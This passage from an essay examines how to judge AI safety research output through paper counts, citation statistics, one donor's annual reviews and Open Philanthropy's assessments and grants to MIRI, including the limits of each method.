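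Stein-Perlman wrote that counting papers, perhaps together with impressions from friends, was the best available way to value different companies' safety publications. He called it crude because it ignores the quality of the papers and can miss useful work in other forms. One commenter on his post took the small number of company papers as strong evidence that most safety research happens elsewhere. Another, Ryan Greenblatt, rejected the method but thought that researchers outside the companies had probably made more progress on safety overall. He based this on his judgment of the work's quality, so the paper count doesn't confirm it.

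### Citations

Citations seem to measure value in a way that a plain count of papers doesn't, since researchers cite papers they find relevant. The largest public source is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publications. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and reports an average of 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

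The average of 33 is favourable for AI safety as ETO defines it, but the definition is very broad. The prominent groups of articles include work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. ETO doesn't separate theory from experiment, and agent foundations can make up only a tiny part of the total. An alignment funder therefore can't infer from the average that either side of the field is doing well.

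The counts also change when compilers revise their datasets. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes better information on authors' employers, a wider classification of research fields and a move to the years 2019 to 2024. In the earlier data, about 12,000 safety articles, or 40 per cent, had an American author. In the newer data, ETO's *AI safety* gives 11,829 American articles but a share of only 21 per cent, which implies a total of about 56,000. Changes in what counts as a safety article, or in how ETO treats articles with no known nationality, are more likely explanations than a real halving of the American share in two years.

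Citations are distributed unevenly, which averages do not show. American safety articles in the newer data average 48 citations. The 1,643 that were among the most cited in the world average 235, and the remaining 10,186 average about 18, so 14 per cent of the articles received 68 per cent of the citations. One popular paper could move an agenda with a few dozen papers from far below the average to far above it, which is a serious problem for comparing theoretical agendas.

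Citations also depend on where the authors work. Microsoft produced 326 safety articles and the Technical University of Munich produced 340, but Microsoft's average about 100 citations each and Munich's about 28. Differences in quality or subject may explain some of this gap. But a well-known company can also attract readers to an ordinary paper, and it can release software or data that other people then have to cite.

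The size of an agenda biases citation counts more strongly against most theory. Suppose every researcher publishes one paper a year, and each new paper has a 20 per cent chance of citing a given earlier paper from the same agenda. The earlier paper would receive 0.6 citations a year from its own agenda if the agenda had three researchers, and 15 if it had 75. The paper in the larger agenda would look 25 times as influential, although researchers in both agendas were equally likely to use the earlier work.

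An evaluator can partly correct for this by dividing each paper's citations by the average for papers of the same age and subject. For example, a theoretical paper with 8 citations in a subject that averages 4 would score 2, while an experimental paper with 40 citations in a subject that averages 33 would score 1.2. The scores depend heavily on how the evaluator defines the subject. The theoretical paper would score far below 1 if the evaluator compared it with machine-learning papers in general.

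Citation counts need to be corrected for age because older papers have had more time to collect citations. The compilers of the 2020 database had no record of when each citation was made, and they decided not to chart citations by year. They also found that papers on the edge of the subject, such as those relevant to self-driving cars, could dominate their lists of the most cited work because these papers had wider audiences. An agenda's rank could therefore depend on whether the compilers had included one or two such papers.

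A citation doesn't show that anyone used the work successfully. Researchers who test a method and find that it fails will cite the papers that proposed it, and others cite a paper as background without having relied on it. To find out which citations represent real use, an evaluator has to read the later papers, so citation counts don't remove the need to judge the work.

### What each count favours

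None of these counts divides research by whether people proved something or ran an experiment. They also differ in which kinds of work they leave out:

| Count | Includes | Omits | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 database | Formal papers from 17 safety organisations | Most independent work; most blog posts in its main totals | Authors who state their concern about advanced AI |
| The 2026 conference count | Safety papers at three machine-learning conferences | Workshops, preprints, posts and theory conferences | Large experimental topics with measurable results |
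| Arb Research | Papers and posts from one year, by agenda | Private work and much early-stage research | Small agendas, when divided by staff |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 papers from three companies | Unpublished work, most posts and papers without the right title words | Commercially useful research that is safe to publish |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability papers from five companies | Research outside those companies | Companies that publish a lot about their products |
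| ETO | English-language articles on a broad definition of safety | Non-public research and articles only in Chinese | Older papers, large subjects and well-known institutions |

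## What expert judgements of output show

An expert who reads the research can give an important paper more weight than a trivial one, which a count can't do. But few people have tried this across several organisations, and each has had to rely on their own view of what alignment needs. A private donor has made the longest series of these judgements, and Open Philanthropy made the most thorough one of a single theoretical agenda when it was deciding whether to fund MIRI.

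### One donor's annual reviews

From 2016 to 2021, a donor with a background in institutional investment published a yearly review of organisations working on AI risk. He likened his role to a securities analyst's. He read much of what each organisation had published that year, judged its value and compared it with the organisation's budget. This gave him a sense of average cost-effectiveness, and he then considered whether a further donation would do more or less good than the average.

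Unlike the extra years of life a health charity provides, a paper's effect on the risk from AI can't be observed, so the donor had to use his judgement. He asked how much progress a paper made on a problem that mattered, and whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. He also valued mathematics highly, because new theorems build on old ones, whereas a new overview of the field tends to replace the last one.

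These criteria favoured theorists. MIRI's work did very well on replaceability because hardly anyone outside MIRI would have produced it. Experimenters were more likely to lose credit, partly because others might have done the same work. In 2017 the donor also withheld credit from papers that made present systems a little safer without addressing the larger problems, because he thought they probably brought dangerous AI closer. Someone with a different view of the risk could have ranked the same papers differently.

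In 2016 MIRI spent about $1.75 million, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, spent about $1.4 million. The donor named five contributions as the year's most valuable. Two were MIRI's, and MIRI had a part in a third. FHI and Google DeepMind jointly produced the fourth, which was on how to interrupt an AI system safely. The fifth, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. He called it arguably the best paper of the year, although it came from none of the organisations he was comparing.

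He was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because it addressed the problem more directly. AI might also arrive by a route that made MIRI's plans unworkable, for example if it was enough to keep adding layers to a neural network. But he believed that nobody else would do MIRI's work, and that it was more vital than FHI's if MIRI was right. He gave to both, with somewhat more going to MIRI. (He published his decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.)

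His donations don't rank groups by output, however, because he was choosing among those that a small donor could help, and most of the leading experimenters weren't among them. In 2017 his favourite paper was possibly an experimental one, in which researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained AI systems from human preferences, but his main donations went to MIRI and to a small group that studies global catastrophes. OpenAI reportedly already had $1 billion in pledges, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley wasn't looking for money, and FHI had asked him to leave it out.

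By 2018 he had been comparing organisations for three years. He thought donors who favoured work on present systems, which lets researchers test their ideas, should lean towards CHAI, and those who wanted researchers to reason directly about superintelligent AI should lean towards MIRI. He wrote that he was still "not sure how to relatively value these two things".

### Turning his verdicts into a ratio

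The donor called some works excellent, though he didn't give scores, and he reported what each organisation had spent. His reviews of 2019 and 2021 therefore allow a crude comparison between MIRI, which was mostly theoretical, and CHAI, whose research was closer to ordinary machine learning.

| Year | Organisation | Spending | Works he discussed | Works he called excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
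| 2019 | MIRI | $6 million | 2 | 1 |
| 2019 | CHAI | $2 million | 6 | 2 |
| 2021 | MIRI | about $7.5 million | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | CHAI | $1.25 million | 12 | 0 |

In 2019 CHAI had one excellent work per million dollars, six times as many as MIRI. In 2021 MIRI had more per dollar, because CHAI had none. Over both years, CHAI had about four times as many per dollar as MIRI, but that figure is based on only four works in total. If the donor had been slightly more impressed by one other MIRI paper, CHAI would have had less than three times as many.

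The ratio also counts all excellent works equally. MIRI's excellent work in 2019 was the paper that introduced the "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which may not be the goal its trainers intended. The paper contained much new terminology and argument but no large experiment. Habryka later listed this line of work among those that had explained why alignment was hard. If he was right, the paper could be worth more than both of CHAI's excellent works. FHI and OpenAI would share the credit, because their researchers helped write it.

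Coverage was also uneven, as in Arb Research's review. CHAI published so much that the donor covered only the papers that interested him most, and he acknowledged that this understated its output. MIRI, by contrast, was keeping most of its results private.

Even in 2017, when MIRI still published, his assessment of its output depended on what he counted. MIRI told him that some of its main achievements that year were posts on its own research forum, including a solution to a problem about agents that model one another. He treated the posts as work in progress and waited for the papers. He said that MIRI's year looked poor on published papers alone, but that anyone who also counted the posts would find MIRI much more productive and might even conclude that its research was speeding up.

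### Judging research that nobody may read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. The donor found this very awkward. Some research might be dangerous to publish, and he didn't want to push anyone into publishing it to get a grant. But a group might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because it had wrongly convinced itself that its secret results were exciting.

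An evaluator learns very little from silence under such a policy, because successful and unsuccessful groups both stay silent. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought MIRI had a 30 per cent chance of doing valuable work before the announcement should still think so after a year of silence. On this reasoning, recording the year's output as zero would be a mistake. But a donor also has to consider what behaviour a grant rewards. If secret work earns full credit, people with nothing to show have a reason to be secretive. Large donors could have solved part of the problem by inspecting the work privately and vouching for it, as the donor suggested.

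In 2018 the donor stopped giving to MIRI after many years of support, because of its lack of disclosure. He made the same decision in 2019, noting that its budget was already quite large. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Most of its engineers left. The news hardly changed the donor's opinion, because he had given the secret research little credit.

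He made less use of an earlier clue from MIRI. In its summary of 2019, MIRI had suggested that progress was slower than it expected, which a year later looked like an early sign of the failure. He gave this little weight at the time because he thought differences between organisations' reports about themselves mostly reflected how optimistic or keen to sell they were. That is a good reason to distrust boasting, but a weaker one for ignoring an organisation that admits to a problem while it is trying to raise money.

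### Why he stopped

In 2017 the donor wrote that he had again failed to reduce the choice of charity to a science, and had instead subjectively weighed productivity against resources. He said he generally didn't check the proofs and trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. He found some of the mathematics hard to follow, including in a paper by Kosoy that he thought impressive. He also found it paradoxical that he valued technical papers much more than papers in ordinary prose but, as a non-expert, was better at judging the prose.

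He also wasn't independent of the people he judged. He had interned at MIRI and applied for a job at FHI, and he had friends at several of the organisations. By 2021 he had so many conflicts of interest, including some he couldn't disclose, that he told readers to assume one for every organisation in the review.

Other informed people often disagreed with him. Several times, people he respected admired work that he found pointless. At other times, they persuaded him that work he had admired was very bad, and he had learned of their opinion only by chance. Experts in a small field often prefer not to criticise one another in public, so they probably agree less than their published praise suggests.

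He stopped after 2021. He later explained that the reviews had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Some donors told him they had used the reviews, sometimes years afterwards, but they usually couldn't say how much difference it had made.

In his last review he tried a kind of expert survey, asking each organisation which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The most common answer by far was the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to individual researchers and small projects. The next most common was some version of "fund something that seems underfunded". Some organisations wouldn't name anyone, and he suspected that the question favoured well-known groups with many friends.

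The result measures future promise rather than past output, because the organisations were saying where additional money should go. It also doesn't favour theory or experiment, since the fund could support both. A survey comparing past results would need direct questions about them, such as which of two named, finished agendas had changed the respondent's own work more.

### Twelve reviewers and one theoretical agenda

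The 2016 assessment of MIRI covered much less ground, but its reviewers were better qualified to judge the mathematics. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it set up a fairly extensive review of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016. All five belonged to agent foundations, and MIRI considered them among its best. Nate Soares, who replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), wrote that the twelve anonymous reviewers were four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside experts.

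Twelve people is a large panel for one grant, but the number who read any one paper could be small. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) begins with a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about reflection, which roughly means letting a formal logical system reason about itself. Only one outside expert and two advisers reviewed it, so one person's unusual opinion would be a third of the evidence.

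Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records that the technical advisers' verdict on agent foundations was mostly negative. They thought it had limited potential to reduce the risk compared with other research. There was a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

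Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research. It hoped the research might improve, and it credited MIRI with an early description of the problem of aligning an AI's values and with increasing the amount of research on it. So the grant rewarded MIRI partly for its influence on the field, even though the reviewers had read only recent technical work. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date and said it had a strong chance of being renewed. The grant equalled about 29 per cent of MIRI's spending that year.

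The private donor complained that Open Philanthropy hadn't compared MIRI with any other organisation. A review of a single organisation can show a funder whether its agenda has serious weaknesses, but not whether the alternatives have worse ones. He also criticised the personal ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed between its staff and MIRI's, which included sharing a house.

### Did the panel see the right papers?

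People later disagreed about what the sample in the assessment represented. The funder said that MIRI itself considered these papers its best. But someone speaking for MIRI said in an online discussion that the funder had left out the only submission written for academic readers, a paper on how agents can hold realistic beliefs about one another. The donor had included that work in his list of the year's best and credited it partly to MIRI.

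A critic in the same discussion understood Soares to mean that MIRI had submitted some technically unimpressive papers because they showed a researcher developing interesting ideas that later led to a bigger result. The critic found this a surprising mistake because MIRI had published little, so many people already doubted the technical quality of its work, and the reviews were a chance to address those doubts.

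According to the donor, the funder had also asked to concentrate on papers by recent employees, because new money would pay for more people like them. This is a sensible way to estimate what extra funding would produce, but the donor thought it could mislead. An organisation can hire productive newcomers while its founders and older staff achieve less and less, and a review of the newcomers' papers would miss the decline.

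The choice of sample could easily change the verdict. Suppose a group's ten papers in a year are worth 20, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 units, an average of 3.5. If reviewers see only the best five, the average is 6.4. If the top paper is then excluded because it has co-authors elsewhere, the average of the remaining four is 3. Reviewers could judge every paper perfectly and still misjudge the group's average by almost a factor of two, depending on who picked the papers and why.

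### What changed in 2017

A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the earlier rate. The funder said it had kept the first grant small because it was unconvinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other research directions and had found the technical quality hard to evaluate.

The private donor attributed the increase largely to one reviewer, who was impressed by MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which traders can buy a ticket that pays out if a statement turns out to be true. The ticket's price serves as the statement's probability. If a trader could make unlimited money at little risk, the prices would be unreasonable, so MIRI's researchers required that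 no such trader could exist. They showed that many desirable properties follow from this requirement.

The donor found the paper very impressive and made it one of his five choices for 2016. He refused to credit MIRI for it again in 2017 because he was comparing one year's output with one year's budget. Open Philanthropy was deciding about future work, so it had good reason to consider the previous year's success.

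It may seem odd for one enthusiastic reviewer to matter so much after a dozen had produced a mostly negative verdict. Whether it is reasonable depends on how the funder combines different opinions. Here are invented estimates by five judges of what two agendas are worth:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 10 | 1 |
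| Agenda B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

A funder should prefer A if it uses the mean and B if it uses the median. Without the fifth judge, A's mean would fall from 10 to 0.5. The mean is the better guide if that judge has understood something the others missed, and the median is better if the judge is mistaken. Neither average shows which is true, so the funder would learn more by asking the fifth judge and the sceptics to read each other's reasons and answer again.

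A funder can reasonably back an agenda with one strong supporter, because it can lose only the money it gives and might gain a great deal. This argument is much weaker for comparing past output, because the results already exist. If only one judge in five can see their value after several years, that should count against them.

Open Philanthropy made its next grant in 2019, adding $2,652,500 over two years. This time a committee investigated the grant, and Open Philanthropy described the basic case for and against supporting MIRI as similar to before. By then MIRI had stopped publishing most of its new results. The three grants come to about $6.9 million. Their size does not show that the funder's opinion of MIRI's output rose steadily, because only the change in 2017 followed a new judgement of the research.

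### Correct work and relevant work

Experts can check some claims without agreeing about AI risk, by repeating an experiment or going through a proof. But they can only argue about whether a definition of agency captures what makes an AI system dangerous. Conceptual research consists almost entirely of claims like that, so reviewers who disagree can't settle the matter with an experiment or a proof.

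Experts can judge whether a proof is correct without knowing whether it is useful for alignment. Fallenstein and Kumar presented their paper on reflection at a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving, where researchers use software to build and check proofs. People there were well placed to judge whether the construction worked, but they had no special knowledge of whether future AI systems would reason in anything like this way. The doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisers were about the value of the whole approach.

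Reviewers can agree about a theorem's mathematics and still disagree about its value. Suppose two reviewers agree that a theorem would be worth 100 units if it applied to real systems, but one gives that a 2 per cent chance and the other gives it 20 per cent. Their estimates of its value are then 2 and 20 units. If a panel reports only an overall score, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers disagree about the theorem's chance of applying to real systems or about the quality of the proof. The person who spoke for MIRI similarly treated MIRI's technical progress on agent foundations as a separate question from how much the agenda would help with alignment.

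Experiments can have the same weakness. In 2019 the donor reviewed an experiment on whether AI agents learn to avoid catastrophes in unfamiliar environments. The catastrophe was stepping into lava in a simple simulated world. He pointed out that the hazard was the same in training and testing, and he suspected the agents did badly only because the penalty for touching lava was small. Reproducing the scores would not have answered his criticism.

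Experimenters can sometimes test relevance more directly. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI studied the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves. They described in English what its artificial neurons did, then built an approximate copy from the description. A wrong description would probably have produced a copy that didn't work, so this tested whether they had understood the original. Agent foundations has few tests like this, since the agents it describes don't exist yet.

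This difference probably biases panels. When reviewers can't agree about relevance, they may give too much weight to what they can agree about, such as the difficulty of a proof or the size of an experiment, and purely conceptual work has neither. Researchers can respond by presenting their work as more conventional than it is. In 2021 FHI published a paper on AI systems that learn by imitation. The researchers explained clearly in a blog post that it was about mesa-optimisers, but the paper itself never used the term. The donor wondered whether academic reviewers were the reason. Anyone who read only the paper would have had trouble seeing why it mattered for alignment.

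The choice of reviewers can bias the judgements in either direction. The people who know most about agent foundations are mainly those who chose to work on it, probably because they thought it was important. Most outsiders have chosen to work on something else. Open Philanthropy used both advisers and outside experts, which helps, but opposite biases cancel out only if they are about the same size. Scoring correctness and relevance separately would at least show where the groups disagree. Someone who distrusts outsiders' opinion of the agenda could then still use their scores for correctness.

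### How the verdicts have held up

Some of these judgements are now old enough to compare with later events. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, the donor named an early paper on training from human feedback as possibly his favourite of the year. He was also right to be cautious about MIRI's secret research.

Both the donor and Open Philanthropy's reviewers worried in 2016 that deep learning might produce powerful AI first and leave MIRI's theory unused. Ten years into the 20-year period the reviewers considered, the most capable AI systems are large neural networks, and developers already use them for some AI research. MIRI ended its technical research in 2024. The reviewers' worry therefore looks much more likely to prove correct than it did in 2016, although the theory could still be useful for later systems.

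Logical induction is harder to assess. The donor hoped it would help steer AI development towards more transparent methods. If Resolution is right that theory non-profits haven't yet influenced the most advanced systems, that hasn't happened so far. The enthusiastic reviewer of 2017 overrated the work if it is judged by the usable techniques it produced. To judge it by its concepts, one would have to find out whether later researchers did anything differently because of it.

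These cases are a handful out of well over a hundred verdicts, and striking ones are easy to remember. A fair test would take every work the donor called excellent between 2016 and 2021, along with a random sample of those he passed over. Readers who didn't know his opinions would then look for evidence that each work had changed what other people did. If the works he called excellent did no better than the rest, donors would have little reason to trust one careful reader over a simple count. The theoretical works would need a longer follow-up than the experimental ones, or the test would repeat the bias against slow research.
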